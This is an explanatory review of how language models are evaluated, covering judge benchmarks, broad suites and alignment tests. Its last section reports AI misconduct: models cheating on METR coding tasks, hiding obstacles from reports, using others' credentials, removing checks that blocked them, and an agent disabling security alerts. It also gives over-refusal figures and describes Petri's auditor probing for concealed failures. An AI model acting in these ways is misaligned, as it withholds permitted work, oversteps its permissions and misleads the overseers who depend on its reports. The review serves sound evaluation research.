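| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 |

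With the correction, asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detail raises its score by less than two points. The correction works less well for the older GPT-4, whose score still varies by 12 points. It scores below Mixtral when both are concise and well above it otherwise. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in quality, because a very short answer can leave out something the user needs.

The correction also raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though this improvement was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places. Some open models, whose responses were more than twice as long, fell eight places, as one would expect if their developers had trained them to do well on AlpacaEval.

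A cheat can exploit the length correction to raise a model's score. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4's responses and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, keeping intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the regression attributed the losses to the short length and raised it to 25.9%. They then added a penalty for large values of φ, so that the regression would attribute as much as possible to the model's quality. This lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected one.

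Arena-Hard corrects for formatting as well as length. Asking Llama-3.1-70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without the correction, but lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8 with the correction. WildBench uses a simpler rule, counting a slight win as a tie if the winning response is longer by more than a set number of characters.

### Separability

A developer comparing two versions of a model needs to know whether a gap in score could be due to chance. Li and colleagues measure how well a benchmark distinguishes models by its separability, the percentage of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. To get the intervals, they draw a new set of verdicts at random from the recorded ones and recalculate the scores, repeating this 100 times. Two models that score 60% and 65% count as separated if each score has a margin of 2 points, but not if the margin is 3 points,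 because their intervals then overlap.

The comparison of the benchmarks used 20 models, which make 190 pairs. The last column of the table is calculated from Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order.

| Benchmark | Pairs separated | Spearman rank correlation with Arena | Pairs in the opposite order to Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 166 (87.4%) | 0.932 | 19 |
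| AlpacaEval 2 | 158 (83.2%) | 0.919 | 21 |
| MT-Bench | 43 (22.6%) | 0.899 | 34 |

Arena itself separated 85.8% of the pairs, using more than 10,000 votes per model. Arena-Hard did slightly better with 1,000 verdicts per model, which is probably the strongest argument for carefully chosen prompts. MT-Bench could not separate most pairs, although its rank correlation was nearly as high as the others'. In an earlier version of this comparison, LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), MT-Bench had a slightly higher rank correlation than AlpacaEval. A developer choosing between the two on rank correlation alone would have picked MT-Bench, which was far worse at telling models apart.

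High separability shows only that the result is unlikely to be an accident of which prompts the benchmark contains. A grader with a consistent bias can separate models confidently in the wrong order. When Li and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus as the grader, Arena-Hard still separated 83.7% of the pairs, but a measure of its agreement with Arena fell from 90.9% to 66.7%. (This measure adds a point for each pair that both benchmarks separate in the same order, subtracts one for each pair that they separate in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs.)

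Li and colleagues advertise a 98.6% correlation with human preferences, which comes from comparing Arena-Hard with Arena's ranking for difficult English prompts after correcting both for style. The 93.2% in the table is the correlation with Arena's ordinary English ranking, without the style correction.

### What a high correlation can hide

Developers mostly use these benchmarks to compare similar models, such as two versions of their own. The published correlations mostly reflect comparisons between very different ones. Spearman's rank correlation is

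ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five developers each have an old model and a new one. Voters slightly prefer the new model in every case, but the benchmark always puts the old one first.

| Model | Arena rating | Rank on Arena | Rank on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, new | 1,410 | 1 | 2 |
| A, old | 1,400 | 2 | 1 |
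| B, new | 1,310 | 3 | 4 |
| B, old | 1,300 | 4 | 3 |
| C, new | 1,210 | 5 | 6 |
| C, old | 1,200 | 6 | 5 |
| D, new | 1,110 | 7 | 8 |
| D, old | 1,100 | 8 | 7 |
| E, new | 1,010 | 9 | 10 |
| E, old | 1,000 | 10 | 9 |

Every model is ranked one place off, so Σd² is 10 and the correlation is 1 − 60/990, or 0.94. All five developers would have concluded that their new model was worse. The correlation is higher with more models. If 19 developers had two models each, making 38 as in the test of AlpacaEval, the same mistakes would give a correlation of 0.996.

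Real rankings contain errors of this kind. Lin and colleagues compared several benchmarks on 14 models, from Gemma-2B to GPT-4 Turbo, which Arena rated 271 points higher. The corrected AlpacaEval had a rank correlation of 0.92 with Arena, yet it ranked Qwen1.5-72B third, while Arena ranked it seventh. It also ranked Qwen above Llama-3-70B, although Arena's ratings implied that voters would prefer Llama about 60% of the time.

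Benchmarks that correlate well with Arena can still rank models differently. On AlpacaEval, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with extra preference training scored 44.7%, ahead of the ordinary 70-billion-parameter version at 34.4%. Arena-Hard and WildBench both ranked the larger model higher. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks, since the small model did about as well as the large one on creative writing and requests for information, but worse on the other kinds of task.

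WildBench's headline correlation of 0.98 is a Pearson correlation, which compares scores instead of ranks, and it was calculated from six models. Arena-Hard's correlation on the same six was 0.91, but with so few models, its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.99. Across all 14 models, the rank correlations were almost equal, at 0.97 to 0.98 for WildBench and 0.965 for Arena-Hard.

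Correlations this high are also common between largely unrelated benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) paired each of 132 benchmarks with the one it correlated with most, and the median correlation was 0.97. Some of these pairs covered unrelated subjects and were based on only five models. Unrelated benchmarks can correlate because the strongest model overall tends to score highest on everything. A new benchmark can therefore correlate well with Arena simply because it measures general capability.

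Using a single baseline causes another problem for models of similar quality. AlpacaEval never compares models A and B directly. It ranks A above B if A wins more often against the baseline, which assumes that the grader's preferences are consistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, most often when the three models were similar in quality.

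More recent tests on models closer in strength give lower correlations. Lushtaku and colleagues had language models re-judge Arena battles between 20 strong models. Apart from one specially trained grader, the graders' rank correlations with human votes were between 0.67 and 0.78, and even the highest of these had a confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.92. The researchers attribute the drop from earlier figures mainly to how close the models are in strength. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranked 22 contemporary models using one grader and different baselines. For 19 of these baselines, Kendall's tau with the human ranking was between 0.35 and 0.51, so between a quarter and a third of the model pairs were in the wrong order.

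*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports a better result, a rank correlation of 0.905 between Arena-Hard and Arena's style-controlled ranking. The correlation rises to 0.946 when each model's Arena-Hard rank is averaged with its rank on IFEval, the benchmark of instructions that code can check. Correcting Arena-Hard for style lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.882, whereas Li and colleagues had found a clear improvement. A correlation measured on one group of models may not hold for another.

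Even a benchmark that matched Arena perfectly would share its faults, which is partly why Dubois and colleagues call Arena only a "silver standard". A benchmark tuned to reproduce Arena's votes will tend to miss the factual errors that voters miss.

### Which benchmarks are still useful in 2026

GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench in 2023, which left little room for better models to score higher. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard v0.1 now have the same problem, because their baselines are models from 2023. In Lushtaku and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 78% on AlpacaEval, 81% on Arena-Hard v0.1 and 85% on MT-Bench. (They used their own grader, so these figures are not comparable with the official leaderboards.) The same model scored 50% on Arena-Hard v2.0, which has new prompts and stronger baselines.

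The older sets can still help people who build small models. When Lushtaku and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 models from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, scores on AlpacaEval and both versions of Arena-Hard rose with each increase in size, with no overlap between the confidence intervals. MT-Bench separated the sizes less clearly. Their program does not include WildBench.

Researchers still use Arena-Hard mostly to test training methods and graders. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports win rates on it for a new way of training models on preferences, and *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) uses the hard prompts of v2.0 to study how changes to the grader affect the results. Arena-Hard scores should be read with care when the developer used a similar grader in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on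 the verdicts of a model grader. With the style correction applied, the trained model came second on both parts of Arena-Hard v2.0, scoring 90.8% for creative writing and 86.2% for hard prompts, while the much larger Athene-V2-Chat scored 24.2% and 14.3%. The small model had probably learned what graders reward, since it is unlikely to have overtaken nearly every larger model at both writing and programming.

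Among newer projects, m-Arena-Hard translates Arena-Hard's prompts into 23 languages. JudgeArena can estimate a model's Arena rating by having a language model compare that model's responses with those of many opponents in recorded Arena battles, rather than with those of a single baseline. In a test on 20 models, the estimates differed from ratings based on human votes by 54 points on average. The estimates are accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but far too coarse to rank the models at the top of Arena's leaderboard.

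## Broad suites with checkable answers, and what coverage adds

Arena's voters often miss factual errors, and benchmarks tuned to agree with Arena tend to miss them too. Broad suites instead use questions whose answers a program can check, and they combine many tests because each one covers little.

### The case for checking by rule

A program applies the same rule to every response, so a model gains nothing from long answers or bold type. A score of 60% means the model got 60% of the questions right, regardless of which other models took the test. Grading costs almost nothing, and anyone who doubts a result can look up the question and expected answer.

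A broad suite can show that a change in training has made a model worse at translation, which a developer who tests only mathematics would miss. Also, if every developer picks its own tests, nobody can compare the results. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues introduced the HELM suite in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). They found that the average model had results on only 17.9% of the suite's main tasks, and they raised this to 96.0% by running the missing tests under the same conditions.

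Errors in a benchmark's answer key make its scores less accurate. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, cite checks that found wrong answers for 5% of the questions in GSM8K and 6.5% in MMLU. A model that answered every MMLU question correctly would therefore score about 93.5%. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter, in *We need better LLM benchmarks*, suspects that models scoring nearly 90% on MMLU may already have reached the highest possible score.

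### HELM, IFEval and LiveBench

**HELM** is a grid. Each row is a scenario, such as answering questions about a passage of text, and each column is a metric. There are seven metrics:

- accuracy
- calibration, or whether a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time
- robustness, or whether typing errors in the question change the result
- fairness, or whether a different dialect changes it
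- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

The original study covered 30 models and 42 scenarios. For the 16 core scenarios, Liang and colleagues measured 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric, and the empty cells in their table show readers which combinations are missing.

Most HELM scenarios come from existing datasets in which the model gives a short answer to a single question. No user replies, changes their mind or asks for a simpler explanation. The mix of subjects can also be lopsided. Reiter counted seven tests of knowledge, two of mathematics and one of translation in HELM-Lite, a smaller version of the suite. If all ten count equally, knowledge makes up 70% of the result. Reiter imagines a developer who needs a model to summarise doctor-patient consultations. To use a suite like this, she would have to assume that a model good at quizzes and mathematics also summarises well, an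 assumption Reiter calls very dangerous.

**IFEval**, by Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), tests only instructions that code can verify. It has 541 prompts, each with one or more of 25 kinds of instruction. A response that follows two of three instructions gets two-thirds when scored by instruction and zero when scored by prompt. A looser version of the check ignores an opening line such as "Sure, here it is", which might otherwise break a rule about how the response should start.

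*Consistent and Distinctive* (Kjorvezir, Djukanović et al., 2026) collected the results of 66 models from a HELM leaderboard. IFEval scores ranged from 56.7% to 95.1%. Grok-3 Mini, a small model, scored highest on IFEval, while Gemini 3 Pro led on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which test knowledge and reasoning. IFEval therefore adds information that the knowledge tests lack. But people also give instructions that code cannot verify, such as "be tactful" or "explain it to a ten-year-old", and IFEval has to leave those out.

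**LiveBench**, by White, Dooley and colleagues (2024), regularly replaces its questions so that few models have seen them in training. The questions cover mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction following, and draw on recent material such as mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and film synopses. In one task, the model has to put the shuffled sentences of a film's plot back in order, and a program compares the result with the original. Every question needs a known answer, which rules out requests for advice, such as whether to accept a job. Replacing questions also makes it harder to compare scores over time, because a new set may be easier or harder than the old one.

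Most of the WildChat queries were open-ended. Suites that need one correct answer per question leave out most such requests, however many subjects they cover.

### What the questions actually cover

A suite can also cover less than its name suggests, or something different. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks in 10 languages. A small language model labelled each question by subject, skill and cultural setting. By these labels, 65.1% of the English questions fell outside the subjects that their benchmark's makers said they were testing. ToolBench, for example, tests the use of software tools, but some of its tasks require knowledge of old basketball teams. The model labelled the subject correctly for 87.1% of a validation set, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain most of the mismatch.

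Benchmarks with similar aims also differ in content. The humanities and social sciences made up more than half of both MMLU and MixEval, another general test, but only 25.5% of the prompts from Arena. The Korean version of MMLU is 76.1% science, technology and mathematics, while the English one leans towards the humanities and social sciences. A model that does worse on the Korean version than on the English one may have trouble with science, with Korean or with both.

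The researchers tested 15 open models to see whether the mix of questions affects rankings. The order of 29.5% of the model pairs reversed between science questions and questions on art and sports. The researchers also drew sets of 1,000 questions at random, evenly by subject, in MixEval's proportions and in Arena's, repeating each method 100 times. On average, a model's English score varied by 3.39 percentage points depending on the method. That is enough to reorder models with similar scores, although the researchers accept that the overall ranking can stay broadly the same. In a set built for a legal chatbot, the top two models changed places.

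*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for 70,000 questions from more than 20 suites. A user describes what they need to test, and a language model writes sample questions for it. The tool looks for benchmark questions with a similar meaning, and a model grader removes clearly irrelevant ones. The researchers then varied one detail of the request at a time. The table gives the share of retrieved questions that a model grader judged fully relevant.

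| "Write a function in ..." | Relevant questions | "Write a ... story" | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 86.7% | fantasy | 75.9% |
| C++ | 74.1% | science fiction | 67.9% |
| Rust | 47.8% | mystery | 65.4% |
| JavaScript | 34.6% | romance | 62.5% |
| Java | 28.6% | horror | 58.3% |
| Go | 10.0% | historical fiction | 51.7% |

A company that writes its software in Go would learn little from a high "coding" score in these suites. The percentages depend on the search tool as well as the questions, but Diddee and colleagues found the same trends with an ordinary word search. The grader is a weaker point, since the ten practitioners who checked a sample of its judgements showed only slight to moderate agreement with one another. They mostly disagreed about whether a question was fully or partly relevant.

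Adding questions on the same topic doesn't always make a ranking more reliable. Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on benchmarks designed for a particular use, and again on questions that the tool had found elsewhere for the same use. Because a small set of questions gives a less exact ranking, they first measured how well equally small samples from the original benchmark reproduced its full ranking. For some uses, the retrieved questions reproduced it nearly as well as those samples did, but for others they largely reversed it. Models that led a multiple-choice quiz on Hinduism came close to last on passages about Hinduism from HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a plausible continuation.

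The researchers found three common causes:

- The format or the scoring differed, as with Hinduism.
- Two benchmarks used one word for different skills. "Solving puzzles" meant counting coloured objects in one and helping with a crossword in the other.
- One benchmark asked for a definition or a short solution, while the other asked the model to apply the same knowledge in a larger situation.

With only eight models, chance could explain some of the reversals. The examples still show why an average of all the "puzzle solving" tests would have no clear meaning.

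### Measuring coverage with entropy

Islam and colleagues measure coverage with normalised entropy. They divide a field into N topics and find the share p_i of questions on each topic i. The measure is

coverage = −Σ p_i log p_i / log N

It is 1 if every topic has the same number of questions and 0 if all the questions are on one topic. With four topics and 100 questions, a split of 25 each gives 1. A split of 70, 10, 10 and 10 gives 0.68, and a split of 50, 50, 0 and 0 gives 0.50.

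They took their topics from the chapters of textbooks and had language models write new multiple-choice questions about each chapter. GPT-5-mini sorted the questions of older benchmarks into the same topics. For machine learning, the results were:

| Source of questions | Number of questions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21 | 0.675 |
| MMLU-Pro | 85 | 0.809 |
| Islam and colleagues' benchmark | 970 | 0.979 |

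The comparison favours the new benchmark because its makers wrote questions for each chapter of the books that define the topics. The measure also penalises small sets. If there were 50 topics, a set of 21 questions could not score above 0.78, even if each question covered a different topic.

Evaluators don't always want an even spread of topics. If 60% of a company's users ask about tax and 1% about pensions, a test that gives both subjects equal space poorly reflects those users' experience. Entropy doesn't measure how users' requests are distributed or whether the list of topics is sensible.

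Higher coverage also does not guarantee that a test will tell models apart. The new personal finance benchmark had a coverage of 0.961, compared with 0.674 for the older FinanceMath, but models' scores were more spread out on FinanceMath (an average of 7.7 percentage points from the mean, compared with 5.9 on the new benchmark). Wide coverage is most useful for finding particular weaknesses. On the machine-learning questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well on recommender systems but very differently on online and sequential learning, which a benchmark with 21 questions could hardly have revealed.

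### Why varied suites have less stable rankings

Wider coverage can also make an overall ranking more fragile. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) compare a suite to an election in which the tasks vote for models. They call a suite cardinal if it averages the scores and ordinal if it uses only the order of the models on each task. HELM is ordinal because it ranks models by how often they beat the others.

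In this example of how each type can go wrong, models A, B and C take three tests, and two weak models, D and E, join later.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 75 | 65 | 75.0 |
| B | 65 | 70 | 85 | 73.3 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 75 | 68.3 |
| D | 40 | 35 | 70 | 48.3 |
| E | 38 | 30 | 68 | 45.3 |

With only A, B and C in the ranking, each model has six comparisons, two on each test. A wins four and B wins three, so A is first. D then joins. It loses to both A and B on mathematics and coding, but on instructions it beats A and loses to B. A and B now have six wins each out of nine and share first place. When E joins with a similar profile, B has nine wins out of twelve and A has eight, so B is first. No answer from A or B has changed. (With three tests, a single newcomer can create or break a tie but cannot overturn a clear lead. This is why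 the full reversal needs E as well.)

The same thing can happen on real leaderboards. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues reported in *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) that removing a low-ranked model could change the leader.

No ordinal rule avoids the problem completely. Zhang and Hardt adapt a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved for elections. For suites with at least three tasks and three models, no rule that works for every possible set of results can meet all of these conditions:

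- No single task decides the whole ranking.
- A model that beats another on every task ranks above it.
- The order of two models depends only on how they rank against each other on each task.

HELM's win rate breaks the last condition.

D and E don't affect averages, but the weights do. If instructions count for half the score and the other tests for a quarter each, B leads A by 76.3 to 72.5. The weights can also shift unintentionally. Suppose half of the mathematics questions have four options and an answer key filled in at random. Every model matches the key on about a quarter of those questions, so A's mathematics score falls from 85 to 55 and B's from 65 to 45. A's lead in mathematics shrinks from 20 points to 10, and B now has the higher equally weighted average, 66.7 against 65.0.

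Zhang and Hardt call such changes irrelevant because the order of the models on each task stays the same. They measure a suite's diversity by how much its tasks disagree about that order:

diversity = 1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m))

Here n is the number of tasks and m the number of models. Each model's total is the sum of its ranks across the tasks, and Σ is the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their average. Models A, B and C have totals of 5, 6 and 7, so Σ is 2 and the diversity is 1 − 24/216, or 0.89. If the models ranked in the same order on every task, the diversity would be 0.

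Across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks for language and images, the more diverse ones were more sensitive to irrelevant changes. None balanced diversity and sensitivity better than a straight line between two useless extremes, a suite that repeats one task and a suite that ranks models at random.

Part of this result follows from the definitions, since adding noise to one task cannot change the overall winner if the same model wins every other task. Zhang and Hardt also report the largest change in rank they could produce, which is much larger than an ordinary update would cause. Some of their "irrelevant" changes also destroy information, such as corrupting an answer key, which matters to a user who cares how far A leads in mathematics. The finding is a good reason to distrust small gaps in a varied suite but a poor reason to test less, since a suite of near-identical tasks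 has a stable ranking only because it leaves out the skills on which models differ.

Diversity in this sense also differs from covering a wide range of subjects. A suite of fifty subjects would have a diversity of 0 if the models finished in the same order in all of them. *Position* (2026), which tests the claims that developers base on leaderboards such as LiveBench's, describes the link between the variety of tasks and the stability of rankings as still needing study.

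### How far a suite can be shortened

Broad suites are expensive to run. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of testing one model on HELM at more than $10,000. Perlitz and colleagues cut the computation for HELM, often by a factor of 100 or more, with little loss of reliability. They test every model on a few questions, then test the models near the top on more, because a rough score is enough for a model clearly in the bottom half.

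Polo and colleagues shorten individual tests to about 100 questions that represent the rest. To choose them, they use the results of earlier models to estimate which questions are hard and which ones the same models tend to get right. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, the estimate from 100 differs from the full score by about 2 percentage points on average. A random sample of 100 would be off by about 3.7 points on average for a model that scores 70%. An error of 2 points is small enough to tell a good model from a poor one, but too large to distinguish two versions of the same model that score a point apart.

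Kjorvezir and colleagues select prompts by their meaning, without using earlier results. They tried this with 66 models on GPQA, IFEval, MMLU-Pro and Omni-MATH, which have between 446 and 1,000 prompts each. The last column of the table, calculated from the rank correlation, shows roughly how many places a model moves.

| Average number of prompts kept | Reduction | Rank correlation with the full set | Typical change in rank |
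|---|---|---|---|
| 593 | 17–23% | 0.997 | 1.5 places |
| 429 | 37–45% | 0.992 | 2.4 places |
| 245 | 62–70% | 0.974 | 4.3 places |
| 118 | 80–87% | 0.942 | 6.5 places |
| 70 | 88–93% | 0.905 | 8.3 places |

IFEval was the hardest to shorten, with an average correlation of 0.92 compared with 0.99 for Omni-MATH. Two IFEval prompts about the same subject may contain very different instructions, so similarity of meaning is a poor way to identify redundant prompts.

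Kjorvezir and colleagues argue that where a short set disagrees with the full one, the short set may be better because it removes near-duplicates that count too heavily. They point out that repeated selections agree with one another, but a biased method would also give consistent results. And if a high correlation with the full set counts as success and a low one as a correction, no result could count against the method. Their description of the method is also contradictory, because they want to keep prompts that differ from one another but define a rule that would keep similar ones.

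All methods that predict a full score from a few questions are less accurate for new top-scoring models. Kjorvezir and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, which found that predictions get worse for models stronger than those used to develop the method. These are often the models people most want to compare.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, changed its main index several times in 2026. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which combines nine evaluations. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the index.

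| Evaluation | What the model does | Tasks | Weight | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | carries out parts of long business projects | 91 | 15% | model graders |
| AutomationBench-AA | operates business software | 657 | 5% | program |
| GDP.pdf | answers questions about long documents | 100 | 5% | model grader with a rubric |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | changes open-source code | 132 | 15% | software tests and a model grader |
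| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | completes tasks by typing computer commands | 66 | 10% | program |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | does the same for scientific work | 70 | 15% | program |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | solves scientific problems | 40 | 10% | external grading server |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | answers factual questions | 3,000 | 15% | accuracy (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%) |
| HLE-Diamond | answers expert questions | 1,000 | 10% | model grader with reference answers |

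At least 45% of the index's weight now depends partly or wholly on model graders, so readers can no longer assume that programs grade a broad suite. The index includes almost no ordinary conversation. Artificial Analysis separately publishes results for IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions that code can check, for the multilingual tests, and for HealthBench, in which models reply to conversations about health.

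In early August, Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1, the highest of any model (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, on which the best models had little room left to improve, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Version 4.3 used a newer Terminal-Bench and replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA. Opus 5 scored 51 on that version, and Claude Fable 5, which had scored 60 on version 4.1 in June, scored 50.

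Both models lost ten points or more because the tests had changed. Opus 5 stayed ahead of Fable 5 but fell from first place to third because two higher-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had come out in the meantime, so its lower rank doesn't reflect the new mix of tests. A chart that joined the August and September scores would make it look as if the models had become much less capable, when they hadn't. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, warns readers to check the date and version for this reason.

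The weights in version 5.0.1 can easily change the order of close competitors. Suppose model X beats model Y by 8 points on FrontierCode, loses by 10 on HLE-Diamond and ties on everything else. X gains 1.2 points on the index from FrontierCode and loses 1.0 from HLE-Diamond, so it leads by 0.2. If the two tests swapped weights, Y would lead by 0.7. Single tasks also differ greatly in value. Solving one more of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science on every attempt adds 0.21 points, about as much as answering 64 more questions correctly in AA-Omniscience adds through accuracy.

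Artificial Analysis does protect the index from the effect that models D and E had in the example. AA-Briefcase rates models by comparing them with one another, so adding new models could change the ratings of older ones. The company therefore freezes each model's rating when that model is added. It then subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a value between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the index, however many weak models are added later.

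## Testing for specific unwanted behaviour

A model can sometimes complete a task in a broad suite by breaking the rules, which may raise its score. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had this problem in 2026 when it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

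### The case for direct tests

Supporters of direct tests argue that general quality scores can't show what a model does when honesty or obedience conflicts with success. Users may like a model that flatters them, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o. They may also approve work the model only claims to have finished. Even Arena, which built its ranking on users' preferences, introduced a leaderboard in July 2026 that also takes factual accuracy into account.

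A good result on one kind of unwanted behaviour doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* that tests of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) mostly check whether they refuse openly harmful instructions and whether they complete complex tasks. An agent could do well at both and still break a safety rule to reach a legitimate goal. For example, it might refuse to help a user forge an inspection record, but forge one itself to meet a deadline.

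Separate tests can also reveal a change that an average could hide. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on two models from late 2026. Both performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work.

### OpenAI's three approaches

In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI says it combines fixed evaluations, observation of real use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour, because nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter.

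For a fixed evaluation, OpenAI takes a failure it already knows about and builds a set of tasks with defined criteria. It runs these on each new model to see whether the problem has shrunk or come back. The evaluations for GPT-6.2 include:

- getting around restrictions, for instance by attacking computer systems outside the task
- hiding or misrepresenting obstacles
- destroying data, exposing sensitive information or exceeding permissions
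- carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents
- breaking the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave

These tests make models easy to compare, but they only cover failures that someone has thought of. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Tasks that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next, so OpenAI has to keep improving the tasks.

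Observing models in use covers a wider range of tasks than testing does. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment during training and can pause a run if it finds them. It also monitors agents that its own staff use. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them too. Few people would have written a test for that misinterpretation. But monitors miss some failures, and a safeguard that blocks an action prevents researchers from seeing what the agent would have done next. OpenAI's staff also use agents differently from its customers.

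Models are hard to compare through observation alone, because users and tasks change. OpenAI therefore takes a fixed set of real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. If the task involves tools, another language model simulates their output, using the recorded tool calls and a copy of the project's files. Errors in the simulation can still reveal to the model being tested that the situation isn't real.

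The third approach uses auditor agents, which repeatedly change a task in response to what the model does. They look for failures that are too rare to show up in ordinary use or too dangerous to wait for. OpenAI's auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. After confirming a new kind of failure, OpenAI can build a fixed evaluation for it.

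### Fixed tests: AILuminate and XSTest

AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, tests how a chat model responds to requests that could lead to harm. It has twelve hazard categories:

- physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
- other harm: non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy, and intellectual property
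- harm that depends on the setting: sexual content and specialist advice, such as medical or legal advice

The official test uses 12,000 hidden prompts, an average of 1,000 per category, and MLCommons has a separate practice set of the same size. Several grader models classify whether each response violates the written standard for its category. The tested model's grade depends mostly on how its share of violating responses compares with that of a reference system, which MLCommons built from small open models. The last column below shows what the grades would mean if 2% of the reference system's responses were violations.

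| Grade | Share of violating responses | With a reference rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| Very Good | less than half the reference rate | below 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1–3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3–6% |
| Poor | more than 3 times the reference rate | above 6% |

To earn the top grade, a model must have fewer than 12 violations in 12,000 responses. The middle grades don't represent fixed levels of safety, so "Good" would become harder to earn if MLCommons chose a safer reference system.

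A model that refused every request would get the top grade on a safety test containing only harmful requests, but it would be useless. XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), tests for excessive refusal with 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. The prompts fall into ten types, including words with two meanings, figurative language and questions about historical events. Another 200 similar prompts are unsafe, so a model can't do well on the whole test by agreeing to everything. Graders sort the responses into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal.

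Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partially refused another 22%. That model is long obsolete, but developers still struggle to balance refusing with answering. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of questions when they were uncertain. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made up more facts. In late 2026, OpenAI adjusted what GPT-6.2 refuses after finding that the new models had become easier to trick into answering high-risk requests.

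Evaluators should read AILuminate and XSTest scores together, because a training change that improves one and worsens the other by a similar amount has probably only made the model more cautious or more permissive.

### Automated search: Petri

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program for automated audits, in October 2025. It involves three language models: the target under test, an auditor and a grader. An audit for concealed failures might go like this:

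1. A researcher writes a short instruction in ordinary language, known as a seed. This one tells the auditor to find out whether the target will hide a failed backup from its user.
2. The auditor plans a scenario and writes the target's system prompt, which makes it the IT assistant of a small company.
3. Playing the user, the auditor asks the target to back up the customer records. When the target runs the backup command, the auditor also plays the computer and returns an error message.
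4. The auditor reads the target's reply and decides what to try next. If the target honestly reports the error, the auditor can mention an urgent deadline, or go back to an earlier point in the conversation and take a different approach.
5. When the conversation ends, the grader reads the whole record and scores it for qualities such as deception and flattery.
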